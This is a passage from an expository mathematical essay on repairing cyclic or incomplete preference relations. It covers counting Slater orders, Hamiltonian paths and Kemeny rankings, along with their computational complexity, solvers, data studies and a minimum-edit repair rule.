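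The agent could also drop preferences instead of reversing them. A set of comparisons whose removal leaves no cycle is a feedback arc set. Bermond (1972), in *Ordres à distance minimum d'un tournoi et graphes partiels sans circuits maximaux*, shows that the smallest sets to remove are also the smallest sets to reverse. Removing a feedback arc set leaves comparisons that have a completion by Szpilrajn's theorem, and that completion reverses only comparisons from the removed set. If the set was as small as possible, the completion has to reverse all of it. Results about smallest feedback arc sets in tournaments therefore also apply to Slater orders.

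### Irredundant repairs and Hamiltonian paths

Every total order of the options repairs a tournament by reversing the preferences it contradicts. So a tournament on n options has n! repairs, most of which reverse more preferences than necessary. We call a repair irredundant if undoing any of its reversals would restore a cycle. A Slater order is always irredundant, but an irredundant repair may be far from the smallest.

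Irredundant repairs correspond to Hamiltonian paths of a tournament, which are well studied in graph theory. A Hamiltonian path lists all the options so that the agent prefers each option to the next. To see why they correspond, take any total order and any pair that it reverses, so that x is above y although the agent prefers y to x. There are two cases.

1. Some option z lies between x and y. Undoing the reversal then creates the cycle x ≻ z ≻ y ≻ x, so the reversal is needed.
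2. x and y are neighbours. Undoing the reversal then just swaps them, which leaves a total order, so the reversal was unnecessary.

A repair is therefore irredundant exactly when it reverses no neighbouring pair, that is, when the agent prefers each option in the list to the next. Undoing several reversals at once cannot give a smaller repair either, because any different total order swaps at least one neighbouring pair in the list, and the repair reversed none of those pairs. So irredundant repairs correspond one-to-one with Hamiltonian paths.

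We can apply this to the seven-option example if the agent fills in its 14 gaps. Suppose it fills nine of them in the direction of its chains, which puts a above everything else and d below everything else. The other five gaps are the diagonals of the cycle b, c, e, f, g. Suppose that there it prefers each option to the one two steps further round. Each of these five options then beats the next two in the cycle and loses to the other two.

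Placing any of the five options highest reverses two preferences. If b is highest, the other four still contain the cycles c ≻ e ≻ g ≻ c and c ≻ f ≻ g ≻ c. These share only the comparison g ≻ c, so reversing that one preference is enough, and only the order c, e, f, g achieves this. The Slater index is 3, and there are five Slater orders, one for each option that can follow a. There are 15 irredundant repairs, because three Hamiltonian paths start from each of the five options.

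The counts depend on how the agent fills the diagonals. If it fills all five in agreement with the order b, c, e, f, g, the only preference that contradicts that order is g ≻ b. There is now one Slater order, a, b, c, e, f, g, d, but still nine irredundant repairs. Across all 32 ways of filling the diagonals, the number of Slater orders is 1, 2, 3 or 5.

Irredundant repairs can outnumber smallest repairs by an arbitrarily large factor. Suppose n ≥ 4 options are in a total order, except that the preference between the top and bottom options is reversed. Restoring that preference is the only smallest repair. But there are 2ⁿ⁻² + 1 irredundant repairs, one for each Hamiltonian path. One path follows the original order, and the others use the reversed preference, with any subset of the middle options before it and the rest after it. With 20 options, there are 262,145 irredundant repairs.

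### How many irredundant repairs there are

László Rédei proved in 1934 that every tournament has an odd number of Hamiltonian paths, so the number of irredundant repairs is also odd. If the tournament has a cycle, there are at least three. Any irredundant repair must then reverse some preference. Some total order keeps that preference, and undoing that order's unnecessary reversals one at a time leads to a second irredundant repair that keeps it too. Since the number of repairs is odd, there must be a third.

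Tibor Szele calculated the average in 1943. Alon (1989), in *The Maximum Number of Hamiltonian Paths in Tournaments*, describes the proof as the first application of the probabilistic method in combinatorics. Suppose we decide every comparison by tossing a fair coin. A given total order is a Hamiltonian path if n − 1 comparisons, one for each neighbouring pair, all come out the right way, which has probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. There are n! orders, so the average number of Hamiltonian paths is

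n!/2ⁿ⁻¹.

For ten options, this is 3,628,800/512 = 7,087.5. For 100 options, it is about 1.5 × 10¹²⁸.

Szele conjectured that no tournament has many more Hamiltonian paths than this average. Alon confirmed this by proving that the number is at most c · n^1.5 · n!/2ⁿ⁻¹ for some constant c, and for large n his proof gives a constant of about 0.46.

1. Add an extra option that beats a random half of the others and loses to the rest. On average, at least a quarter of the Hamiltonian paths then close up into cycles through all n + 1 options, so it is enough to bound the number of such cycles.
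2. In such a cycle, each option has a different successor, which it beats. The number of ways of assigning different successors to all the options is therefore an upper bound. It equals a quantity called the permanent of the table of wins and losses.
3. A theorem by Lev Brégman bounds the permanent by a product with one factor for each option, which depends only on how many others that option beats. The product is largest when all the options have as nearly as possible the same number of wins.

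Adler, Alon and Ross (2000) show in *On the Maximum Number of Hamiltonian Paths in Tournaments* that, for large n, the maximum number of Hamiltonian paths is at least about e ≈ 2.72 times the average. They divide nearly all the comparisons into triangles that share no comparisons, and make each triangle a cycle in a random direction. Each triangle whose three options are next to each other in a list doubles the chance that the list is a Hamiltonian path. The number of such triangles in a random list is close to a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so these doublings multiply the average by about e. Adler and colleagues also report that Ehud Friedgut and Jeff Kahn reduced Alon's upper bound by a factor of n^(1/16).

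Every Slater order is a Hamiltonian path, so Alon's bound also applies to the number of Slater orders. The bound is unlikely to be close, however. In *Médianes métriques et latticielles*, Hudry, Leclerc and colleagues (2004) write that theoretical and experimental results both suggest that the largest number of Slater orders is well below the number of Hamiltonian paths.

### How many Slater orders there can be

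Replacing each option in a three-cycle with another three-cycle produces a tournament with many Slater orders. The tournament has nine options in three groups, X, Y and Z, and the preferences within each group form a cycle. The agent prefers every member of X to every member of Y, every member of Y to every member of Z, and every member of Z to every member of X.

Every order of these nine options reverses at least 12 of the 36 comparisons. To prove this, number the members of each group from 1 to 3 and take the nine triples with one member from each group whose numbers add up to a multiple of 3. Each triple is a cycle, and any two options from different groups belong to exactly one of them, because their numbers determine the number of the third. These triples and the three groups form 12 cycles that share no comparison and use all 36. Any order must reverse at least one comparison in each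 cycle. Ranking X above Y above Z, with one reversal inside each group, reverses exactly 12, which are the nine comparisons between Z and X and the three inside the groups. According to Bermond, no tournament on nine options needs more than 12 reversals.

We can also count the Slater orders exactly. An order with 12 reversals must reverse exactly one comparison in each of the 12 cycles. The same argument works for triples whose numbers sum to one or two more than a multiple of 3. So a Slater order reverses exactly one comparison in every triple with a member from each group.

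Suppose the top option, x, is from X. If some z came above some y, the order x, z, y would reverse two comparisons, so all of Y must be above all of Z. Similarly, no member of X can have a y above it and a z below it. A Slater order with x on top must therefore list one, two or three members of X, then all of Y, then all of Z, then any remaining members of X. The same reasoning applies when the top option is from Y or Z, which makes nine patterns, one for each place to cut a circle made up of X, Y and Z. Each group has three possible internal arrangements, so there are 3³ × 9 = 243 Slater orders, about one in 1,493 of the 362,880 total orders.

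The same tournament has 3,159 irredundant repairs, one for each Hamiltonian path. A path must visit the groups in the cyclic order X, Y, Z, and can return to a group. There are three ways to cover a group in one pass, six in two passes and six in three. Adding up the paths with three to nine passes gives 81 + 162 + 324 + 4 × 648 = 3,159. The 243 Slater orders are the paths with three or four passes.

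Each group in this example is a module in the sense of the previous section, and modules also help to find a Slater order. *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP* (2021) proves that if an option comes first in some Slater order, then it comes first in one that keeps the members of every module together. But counting only orders of this kind would give too low a total. In the nested cycle, 81 of the 243 Slater orders keep all three groups together, and the other 162 split one group between the top and the bottom of the list.

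One can repeat the construction. Replacing each option of a three-cycle by a copy of the nine-option tournament gives 27 options, and at least 27 × 243³ = 387,420,489 Slater orders. In general, if n is a power of 3, the construction gives at least

3^((3n − 2 log₃ n − 3)/4)

Hudry and colleagues credit Frédéric Woirgard's 1997 work with a lower bound on the largest possible number of Slater orders. The bound is 3 for three options and 243 for nine, which matches the counts above, and it grows roughly like 2.28ⁿ. The upper bound from Hamiltonian paths grows much faster, roughly like n!/2ⁿ. For 27 options, the average number of Hamiltonian paths is about 1.6 × 10²⁰, compared with the 387 million Slater orders of the nested cycle. *Slater orders and Hamiltonian paths of tournaments* (2000) also bounds the maximum number of Slater orders, using special tournaments for the lower bound and Hamiltonian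 paths for the upper. The exact maximum is unknown.

Changing a single comparison can change both the number of Slater orders and which orders they are. *Remarks on Example 10*, a note on a tournament of nine options numbered 1 to 9, reports 2,383 Hamiltonian paths and 40 Slater orders, each with ten reversals. Six of the nine options come first in at least one Slater order. If the agent changes only its preference for option 1 over option 9, one of 36 comparisons, the number of Hamiltonian paths rises to 2,537, while the number of Slater orders falls to 11, and only three options come first in any of them. The new Slater orders also have ten reversals each, but none of them is among the original 40. Changing one comparison moves every order's number of reversals up or down by exactly one, so an order that needed ten reversals before cannot need ten afterwards. The 11 new Slater orders all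 needed 11 reversals before the change.

### Random tournaments

The size of the smallest repair is well understood for random tournaments, in which a fair coin decides each comparison. In any tournament, it is at most half of the n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, because an order and its reverse together contradict each comparison once, so one of the two contradicts at most half. Paul Erdős and John Moon showed in 1965 that the worst tournaments come close to this limit when n is large. Bermond's version of the proof is a counting argument. There are only n! total orders, and only a limited number of tournaments are within a given number of reversals of each. If that number of reversals is clearly below half of the comparisons, only a tiny share of all tournaments are that close to any order.

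The same argument shows that, with 100 options and 4,950 random comparisons, the probability that at least one of the 100! orders contradicts 1,517 or fewer comparisons is below one in a thousand. The smallest repair therefore almost certainly reverses between 1,518 and 2,475 comparisons, or 31 to 50 per cent. As n grows, this share approaches one half, so a Slater order for many options keeps only slightly more than half of the random comparisons.

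Hudry and colleagues describe a method by Svatopluk Poljak, Vojtěch Rödl and Joel Spencer that finds, for any large tournament on n alternatives, an order that agrees with half of the pairwise preferences plus a number proportional to n^1.5. The method takes on the order of n³ log n steps. Spencer and Wenceslas Fernandez de la Vega showed that, for random tournaments, no order can exceed half by more than a constant times n^1.5.

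Much less is known about how many Slater orders a random tournament has. For up to five options, one can work through every case by hand.

| Options | Tournaments | Average number of irredundant repairs | Average number of Slater orders | Tournaments with one Slater order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 (75%) |
| 4 | 64 | 3 | 1.5 | 48 (75%) |
| 5 | 1,024 | 7.5 | 1.99 | 600 (59%) |

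The average number of irredundant repairs follows Szele's formula and soon grows very large. The average number of Slater orders rises slowly over this range. Most of these small tournaments have only one, although a five-option tournament can have as many as five. Five options are too few to show whether either pattern continues.

### Computing and counting Slater orders

The table method from the previous section also works here, with small changes. For every set S of options, we record the smallest number of reversals r(S) needed to put S in order, and the number of orders c(S) that achieve it. If x comes last in S, it contradicts one preference for every other member of S that x beats. Call the number of these w(x, S). Then

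r(S) = the minimum over x in S of r(S − x) + w(x, S),

and c(S) is the sum of c(S − x) over every x that achieves this minimum. The empty set needs no reversals and has one order. For the full set, r is the Slater index and c is the number of Slater orders. In Maurice's case, each pair needs no reversals and has one best order. Each of the three options can come last at a cost of one reversal, so the count is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

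The running time is again about n · 2ⁿ steps, but the table now always includes all 2ⁿ sets, because no fixed comparisons rule any of them out. To count irredundant repairs instead, one records the number of Hamiltonian paths for every set and every possible last option, which needs up to n times as many entries.

If the options split into layers such that the agent prefers everything in one layer to everything in the next, the Slater index is the sum of the layers' indices, and the number of Slater orders is the product of the number for each layer. In the seven-option example, this leaves only the five options of the cycle to work out. Bermond also shows that the first option in a Slater order beats at least half of the others, and that each later option beats at least half of those below it. Otherwise, moving the option to the bottom would save reversals. He uses this fact in a procedure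 for listing all the Slater orders, which he estimates takes about n · 2ⁿ⁻² steps. The procedure cannot simply start with the option that has the most wins, since in one seven-option tournament he gives, that option comes first in none of the Slater orders.

A quick lower bound can sometimes show that an order is optimal without a search. If a tournament contains k cycles that share no comparison, every repair needs at least k reversals. This bound settled the nine-option nested cycle, but it can be lower than the true minimum. *Remarks on Example 10* finds nine such cycles in a tournament that needs ten reversals, and it supports the figure of ten by computation because its attempts at a short proof failed.

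#### Worst-case difficulty

Finding even one Slater order is hard, whereas finding one completion is easy, although counting completions is hard. When Hudry and colleagues wrote in 2004, it was not known whether a fast method for finding a Slater order existed. Soon afterwards, several researchers, including Alon and Vincent Conitzer, proved the problem NP-hard, so a fast method would imply P = NP. *On the complexity of Slater's problems* (Hudry, 2010) then studied several variants, including finding an option that comes first in some Slater order and checking whether a given option does.

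A yes-or-no question is in the class coNP if every "no" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. The question "Is this a Slater order?" is in coNP, since an order with fewer reversals proves that the answer is no. So is "Is this the only Slater order?", because another order with no more reversals proves that it is not. Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, proves that both questions are coNP-complete, meaning they are among the hardest in the class. This holds even when the tournament records the majority preferences of just three rankings, the case covered in the next section.

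Questions about all the Slater orders at once are probably harder still. *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP* shows that deciding whether a given option comes first in some Slater order is as hard as any problem a polynomial-time algorithm could solve with one batch of questions to an NP oracle. Madarasi shows that it is equally hard, again with only three rankings, to decide whether some Slater order puts x above y, or whether all of them do.

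A computer can quickly check whether a proposed order is a completion, so counting completions is in #P. These results show that no such quick check exists for Slater orders unless P = NP. Approximate counting by random walk is also harder for Slater orders, because the walk must start from a Slater order, which is itself hard to find.

#### Solvers

These results concern the worst case, and solvers can often handle more options than the table method. Most exact solvers use branch and bound, which builds orders piece by piece and abandons a partial order once it can no longer beat the best order found so far. Hudry and colleagues report that such a program needed about 1,000 seconds for random tournaments on 36 options, where a full table would have 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, entries. The same program took about one second on more structured data, in which 25 simulated voters compared 100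 options and the comparisons had different weights. These timings are from 2004, so current hardware should be faster.

Another approach is to write the problem as an integer linear program, with one yes-or-no variable for each pair and a constraint that rules out a cycle in each triple. Commercial solvers can then find a Slater order and prove that it is optimal. The note on Example 10 used one such solver, CPLEX, to check results from A.B.C.D., an older program by Alain Guénoche that lists all the Slater orders of small tournaments.

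Approximate search is faster but doesn't prove that the orders it finds are optimal. Hudry and colleagues describe tests of a "noising" method, which searches for better orders while adding random disturbances to the data. The tests covered 5,790 tournaments with up to 100 options, and the method found an optimal order on the first run for all but six of them and on the second run for those six.

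Most of these programs return a single Slater order, which a user may mistake for the only one. The user can check by adding a constraint that excludes that order and running an exact solver again. If the smallest number of reversals rises, the first order was unique. Repeating this step lists all the Slater orders, but it is practical only when there are few. For the nested cycle on 27 options, it would take more than 387 million runs.

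*Tournament Ranking* (2026) gives a fast exact method for a class of tournaments, of any size, built by joining small blocks. It combines network flow with dynamic programming, which solves the problem block by block and stores the results. The method also works when the comparisons have different weights. Its running time grows at most in proportion to n⁵, where n is the number of options. For n = 100, that is about 10¹⁰ steps, compared with about 10³² for the table method.

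## Counting Kemeny rankings when preferences come from several sources or have strengths

Slater's rule counts all reversals equally, which is too crude for an agent that holds some preferences more firmly than others, or whose preferences summarise several rankings. Howard Raiffa's Mr Jones, for example, judges properties by cost, space and location, and prefers whichever of two properties wins on most criteria. If no criterion ranks two properties equal, he gets the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A only when one criterion ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each criterion is consistent on its own, so the cycle comes from the majority vote.

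In 1959 John Kemeny proposed working directly from the rankings, which we call sources. They may come from different criteria, different people, or one agent in different contexts. The Kendall–tau distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they order oppositely, so A, B, C is at distance 2 from B, C, A. A Kemeny ranking is a total order with the smallest possible sum of distances to the sources.

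### Reversed majorities and their margins

Suppose more sources rank x above y than y above x. The margin of x over y is the difference between the two numbers. An order that puts x above y disagrees with the minority, and an order that puts y above x disagrees with the majority, which is larger by exactly the margin. Adding up over all pairs gives

total distance = B + the sum of the margins of the majorities that the order reverses,

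where B is the sum of the minorities over all pairs. B is the same for every order, so a Kemeny ranking is an order that reverses the smallest total margin. In Mr Jones's case, B is 3 and every margin is 1. The orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B each reverse one majority, for a total distance of 4, and the other three orders each reverse two, for a total of 5. He therefore has three Kemeny rankings. Whenever all the margins are equal, as here, the Kemeny rankings are the Slater orders of the majority relation.

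Margins can also represent the strength of a single agent's preferences. Suppose Maurice's fear of the mountains has strength 3, his boredom with sightseeing strength 2, and his worry about being cowardly strength 1. His only Kemeny ranking is then home, Rome, mountains, which reverses just his weakest preference, for the mountains over staying at home.

Strengths and sources are two descriptions of the same problem. *Kemeny Consensus Complexity* (Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra, 2021) uses a construction by David McGarvey that turns any preference x ≻ y into two rankings. The first lists x, then y, then the other options. The second lists those other options in reverse order, then x, then y. The two rankings disagree about every pair except x and y, so together they give x a margin of 2 over y and leave every other margin unchanged. Repeating this for each preference as many times as its strength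 reproduces any set of whole-number strengths, doubled.

In the seven-option example, let b ≻ c have strength 1 and the other six comparisons strength 2. McGarvey's construction then needs 26 rankings, and the 14 pairs that the agent never compared have margin zero. Every order must reverse at least one comparison in the cycle, and b ≻ c is the weakest. So the Kemeny rankings are the 29 completions of the other six comparisons. The strengths determine which comparison to reverse, but not how to order those 14 pairs.

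The table method for Slater orders also counts Kemeny rankings with one change, which is to make the penalty for putting x last a sum of margins instead of a number of comparisons. Romano, Coraggio and colleagues (2026) point out in *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets* that the data enter the problem only through a single table of pairwise totals, so once a program has this table, its running time doesn't depend on the number of sources. They also show that if no source contains ties, some ranking without ties is always among the best, because one can order any tied group in one direction or the other without increasing the total distance.

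When a source omits some options, the count depends on why it omitted them. Suppose the only source ranks a above b and does not mention c or d. If it never considered c and d, the only comparison is a ≻ b, and 12 orders are optimal. If it omitted them because it ranks them lower, a and b both rank above c and d, and only two orders are optimal. Romano and colleagues recommend stating which convention one has used. They also distinguish between treating the omitted options as equally good and treating them as unranked, but this does not affect a count of total orders, since a tie adds the same penalty whichever way an order breaks it.

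### Two sources

When there are two sources, the pairs they disagree on have margin 0 and the pairs they agree on have margin 2. An order therefore has the smallest total distance exactly when it keeps every comparison the sources share, so the Kemeny rankings are the completions of those shared comparisons.

For example, the rankings a, b, c, d and b, a, d, c both place a and b above c and d, but they disagree about the order within each pair. This leaves 2 × 2 = 4 Kemeny rankings, each at total distance 2 from the two original rankings.

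If two sources disagree about k pairs, there are between k + 1 and 2ᵏ Kemeny rankings. The upper limit is the general bound for a partial order with k gaps. The lower limit holds because k swaps of neighbouring options, each removing one disagreement, turn one source's ranking into the other's. The k + 1 orders along the way all keep the shared comparisons, so they are all Kemeny rankings. *Parameterized Aspects of Distinct Kemeny Rank Aggregation* (De, Mittal and colleagues, 2023) discusses a pair of rankings that reaches the upper limit, where the second ranking swaps the first option with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. With 20 options, this gives ten disagreements and 1,024 Kemeny rankings. If the second ranking is the reverse of the first, all n! orders are Kemeny rankings.

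If two sources hold the two rankings that showed the seven-option example has dimension two, their Kemeny rankings are the example's 29 completions.

Finding a Kemeny ranking of two sources is trivial, since each source is itself a Kemeny ranking. Counting the Kemeny rankings of two sources is #P-complete by Dittmer and Pak's result for relations of dimension two, since a fast method recovers two sources from any such relation. Adding any ranking and its reverse to the sources raises the total distance of every order by the same amount, so counting is at least as hard for every larger even number of sources.

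These counts hold only if the two sources have exactly equal weight. If one has even slightly more weight, it decides every disagreement, so its ranking is the only Kemeny ranking.

### Three sources

Mr Jones's Kemeny rankings are the same as the rankings his three criteria give, but a Kemeny ranking need not match any source's ranking. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra give an example in which three sources rank the options a, b, c, d; c, a, d, b; and b, c, d, a. The Kemeny rankings are a, b, c, d; b, c, a, d; and c, a, b, d, and only the first matches a source's ranking.

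Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026), in *Tournaments determined by three and five voters*, report that majority votes among three rankings can produce any tournament on up to seven options, but not every tournament on eight. So three sources are enough for the seven-option tournament of the previous section, in which each member of the cycle beats the next two. They could be

- a, b, c, e, f, g, d
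- a, e, f, g, b, c, d
- a, g, c, f, b, e, d.

All three sources put a first and d last, and they split two to one on each of the ten pairs within the cycle. The five Slater orders are therefore also the Kemeny rankings, each at total distance 13. The first two sources' rankings are among them. The third source's ranking reverses four majorities instead of three, so its total distance is 14.

Three sources can also leave very many Kemeny rankings. In the nested cycle on nine options, suppose the sources order the groups X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y, and rotate the members of each group in the same way. They then split two to one on every pair, so all 243 Slater orders are Kemeny rankings. The sources can still split two to one on every pair when the cycles are nested further, so the number of Kemeny rankings can grow roughly like 2.28ⁿ even with three sources.

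#### Computational difficulty

In 2001 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proved that finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard for four sources and every larger even number, and asked whether it is also hard for three. Later work extended the result to seven sources and every larger odd number. The cases of three and five stayed open until July 2026, when Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, and Madarasi independently proved that both are NP-hard. Peters reports that the AI system GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, working on its own, found a proof for five sources in nearly seven hours, and later one for three sources in about four hours. He then simplified the proof with the help of AI systems and checked it by computer.

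Both proofs start from the maximum-cut problem, which is to divide the points of a network into two sides, left and right, so that as many links as possible cross between them. In Peters's version, each point becomes a group of six blocks of options, A to F. The majorities follow alphabetical order except that D beats A, E beats B and F beats C. Only two orders of the blocks, ABCDEF and DAEBFC, reverse as few as three of these majorities, and the choice between them represents the point's side. Each link adds two more options. One can be placed at its minimum distance only if an end of the link is on the left, the other only if an end is on the right. Both can be placed this way exactly when the link crosses, so the smallest total distance gives the size of the largest cut.

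When three sources split two to one on every pair, their Kemeny rankings are the Slater orders of the majority relation. Madarasi's results on checking an order and comparing two options therefore also apply here. The table lists these results along with his results on total distance and first place.

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Does any order have a total distance of at most k? | NP-complete |
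| Does x come first in some Kemeny ranking? In all of them? | As hard as any problem solvable with one batch of questions to an NP oracle |
| Does some Kemeny ranking put x above y? Do all of them? | The same |
| Is this order a Kemeny ranking? Is it the only one? | coNP-complete |

Some pairs are nevertheless easy to settle. If the margin of x over y is greater than the sum of the margins by which other options beat x, every Kemeny ranking puts x above y, because otherwise moving x up to just above y would reduce the total distance. The same holds if the margin is greater than the sum of the margins by which y beats other options, since one could then move y down to just below x. *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (Phung and Hamel, 2026) gives a stronger test that combines the two moves and uses settled pairs to settle more. Every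 Kemeny ranking is a completion of the settled comparisons, so the number of completions is an upper bound on the number of Kemeny rankings. In the seven-option example with three sources, the simple test settles every pair that includes a or d. This reduces the 5,040 possible orders to 120, of which five are Kemeny rankings.

### More than two thirds

There is only one Kemeny ranking if, for every pair of options, more than two thirds of the sources agree on which is better. If the majorities formed a cycle x ≻ y ≻ z ≻ x, the sizes of the three majorities would add up to more than twice the number of sources. This is impossible, because each source's ranking agrees with at most two of the three comparisons. A tournament with no cycle of three options has no cycles at all, so the majority relation is a total order. It is the only Kemeny ranking because every other order reverses at least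 one positive margin. We can find it by counting the supporters of each comparison.

A majority of exactly two thirds is not enough to rule out cycles, because two of Mr Jones's three criteria support each comparison in his cycle. Madarasi shows that the worst-case difficulty also changes at this point. With 100 sources, the problem is easy if at least 67 of them agree on every pair, but NP-hard if we require only 66. To see why, take a hard problem with three sources that split two to one on every pair. Use 32 copies of each source, then add two more rankings and the reverse of each. This gives 100 sources, exactly 66 of which support each majority preference, and leaves the Kemeny rankings unchanged.

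There can also be a unique Kemeny ranking below the threshold. Suppose ten sources prefer a to b by 7 to 3, b to c by 7 to 3, and c to a by 6 to 4. The majorities form a cycle, but reversing c ≻ a adds only 2 disagreements with the sources, while reversing either of the others adds 4, so a, b, c is the only Kemeny ranking. De and colleagues mention that the Kemeny ranking is also unique if the options lie along a line, each source ranks options lower the further they are from its favourite in either direction, and the number of sources is odd. Three people choosing a room temperature may well satisfy this condition, even if they disagree about which temperature is best.

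### How many Kemeny rankings occur in data

De and colleagues describe the literature on counting Kemeny rankings as limited. Some figures come from Amodio, D'Ambrosio and Siciliano (2014), who tested faster search methods in *Accurate algorithms for identifying the median ranking*. They simulated 240 sets of rankings, each from about 200 judges, and used an exact search to find all the best rankings.

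| Options | Options ranked by each judge | Mean number of best rankings | Median | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | all | 1.2 | 1 | 3 |
| 9 | all | 1.2 | 1 | 9 |
| 15 | all | 2.6 | 1 | 18 |
| 20 | all | 2.6 | 1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 9 | 5 | 7.4 | 4 | 31 |
| 15 | 10 | 451 | 8 | 7,761 |

There was usually only one best ranking when the judges ranked everything, but often many when they did not. The judges with incomplete rankings also agreed less with one another, so the simulations do not show how much of the difference is due to the omissions. Amodio and colleagues allowed ties in the best rankings, so these figures are not exactly counts of total orders.

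There was a single best ranking for the 15,449 voters who ranked five candidates in the American Psychological Association's 1980 presidential election, and another for 130 students who ranked seven sports. A set of 21 weighted and sometimes incomplete rankings of 15 objects had three best rankings.

Their fast search also found three equally good rankings of the 50 American states, based on 104 rankings by population, health spending, crime and other measures. An exact search was not feasible. There must be at least a fourth equally good ranking. The three differ only in whether Delaware comes just above or just below Texas and Illinois, and in whether Kentucky comes just above or just below Mississippi, Arkansas and Hawaii. These two choices involve different pairs of states, so their effects on the total distance add up. Since neither choice alone changes the total, all four combinations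 are equally good, but the search did not report the one with Delaware below and Kentucky above. A search that returns several best rankings therefore gives only a lower bound on their number.

Research on rankability, meaning how well a dataset supports any ranking, also looks at how much the best rankings differ. *On the Linear Ordering Problem and the Rankability of Data* (2021) uses the degree of linearity, which is the share of the pairwise data that agrees with a best ranking, and the optimal diameter, which measures how far apart the best rankings are. In an example that combines several college rankings, the best rankings disagree about the order of certain schools, but each agrees with about 75 per cent of the data. The degree of linearity is the same for every best ranking, so it cannot show how many there are.

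One case can also have more Kemeny rankings than another even though its rankings disagree about a smaller share of the pairs. The two sources on 20 options that swap neighbours have 1,024 Kemeny rankings, but no two disagree about more than 10 of the 190 pairs. If we treat each block in Peters's group of six as a single option, there are only two Kemeny rankings, and they disagree about 6 of the 15 pairs.

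*Rankability and Linear Ordering Problem* (2022) criticises all measures that depend only on the best rankings and their score, because they discard information about the probabilities behind the data. A dataset with one best ranking may have thousands of others that are almost as good. De and colleagues partly address this with algorithms that list as many different rankings as the user requests, either among the best or within a chosen factor of the smallest total distance. Several take about as long as finding a single Kemeny ranking. One purpose is to let users choose among good rankings by criteria that the sources do not cover, such as gender balance.

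### Arguments for and against Kemeny's rule

The main theoretical argument for the rule is a theorem Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978. As Phung and Hamel summarise it, Kemeny's is the only rule with four properties. It respects majorities, treats all options alike whatever their names, and puts any option that beats every other by a majority in first place. It is also consistent, meaning that if two groups of sources have at least one Kemeny ranking in common, the Kemeny rankings of the combined group are exactly the ones they share.

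Because the Kemeny rule is consistent, a new source that matches one of the existing Kemeny rankings eliminates all the others. If Mr Jones adds a fourth criterion that ranks the properties in the order A, B, C, only that one of his three Kemeny rankings remains.

A different argument treats the sources as imperfect reports of one true ranking. In a model by Colin Mallows, the probability that a source reports a given ranking is proportional to e^(−θd), where d is the ranking's distance from the true one and θ is a positive number measuring how reliable the sources are. If the sources are independent, the probability of all their reports together is proportional to e^(−θD), where D is the total distance. The Kemeny rankings are therefore exactly those that make the reports most likely.

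On this reading, a count of Kemeny rankings may leave out much of the uncertainty. Suppose all six orders are equally likely to be Mr Jones's true ranking before he looks at the criteria. If θ = 0.7, his three Kemeny rankings together have a probability of about 67 per cent afterwards. If θ = 0.1, they have only 52 per cent, and the three orders left out of the count are almost as likely. The model also assumes that a true ranking exists. That may be reasonable for several judges of one contest, but not for criteria such as cost and location, which don't measure the same thing.

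The rule also ignores how far apart a source places two options. If A costs one pound less than B but B is in a much better location, the two criteria cancel. One could give the comparisons different strengths, but the count would then depend on how someone decides to weigh a pound against a better location.

Another objection is that a narrow majority can determine the whole ranking. Suppose 51 sources rank three options a, b, c and the other 49 rank them c, b, a. The only Kemeny ranking is a, b, c, as if the 49 did not exist. Peters mentions an alternative, Squared Kemeny, which minimises the sum of the squared distances and behaves more like an average than a median. Here it selects two rankings, b, a, c and a, c, b, each one step from the majority's ranking towards the minority's. The number of best rankings therefore depends on whether one adds up distances or their squares.

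The choice of sources also affects the Kemeny rankings. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra give an example with five sources. Three rank the options a, b, c, one ranks them a, c, b, and one ranks them c, b, a. The only Kemeny ranking is a, b, c. Someone who wants a, c, b can make it one of two Kemeny rankings by leaving out one of the three sources that rank the options a, b, c, which creates a tie between b and c. Leaving out the source that disagrees most with a, c, b, which is c, b, a, does not change the result. If the sources are an agent's preferences in different contexts, the result can therefore depend on how many similar contexts one includes.

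## Relations with both gaps and cycles, and the choice of repair rule

An agent whose preferences form a cycle usually has gaps as well, because few agents compare every pair of options. The seven-option example has one cycle, so it has no completions, and 14 gaps, so it is not a tournament. So neither of the earlier counts applies to it directly. A repair rule has to specify which comparisons to give up and how to treat the gaps. Depending on the rule, this example is left with anywhere from 24 to 120 orders.

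### The minimum-edit method

The online writer niplav proposed one such rule in *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, the standard axioms for rational preference, include completeness and transitivity. The method treats the relation as a set of comparisons, and each edit adds or removes one comparison. A minimum-edit order is a total order reachable with the fewest edits. Filling a gap takes one edit, while reversing a preference takes two, a removal and an addition.

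niplav proves that the minimum-edit orders are exactly the orders one gets by removing a smallest feedback arc set and then completing what is left. The main step is to count comparisons. A total order of n options contains n(n − 1)/2 of them. Suppose the relation has E comparisons and the order discards R of these. It keeps E − R, so it has to add n(n − 1)/2 − E + R. The total number of edits is

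n(n − 1)/2 − E + 2R.

Only R depends on which order we choose, so the minimum-edit orders are those that discard the fewest comparisons. The discarded comparisons always form a feedback arc set, because the ones that remain belong to a total order and cannot contain a cycle. Conversely, by the same argument as for tournaments, if we remove a smallest feedback arc set, every completion of the remaining comparisons discards exactly that set.

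For the seven-option example, the formula gives 21 − 7 + 2 = 16 edits. One edit removes a comparison from the cycle, 14 fill the gaps, and one adds the removed comparison in reverse.

If a relation has no cycles, R is zero and the minimum-edit orders are its completions. If the relation is a tournament, they are its Slater orders, so finding even one is NP-hard. In an earlier draft, *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, niplav asked whether adding information to a preference relation changes it more than removing information. The formula shows that the answer does not affect which orders this method selects. Every extra removal requires one extra addition, so any positive weights on the two kinds of edit select the same orders.

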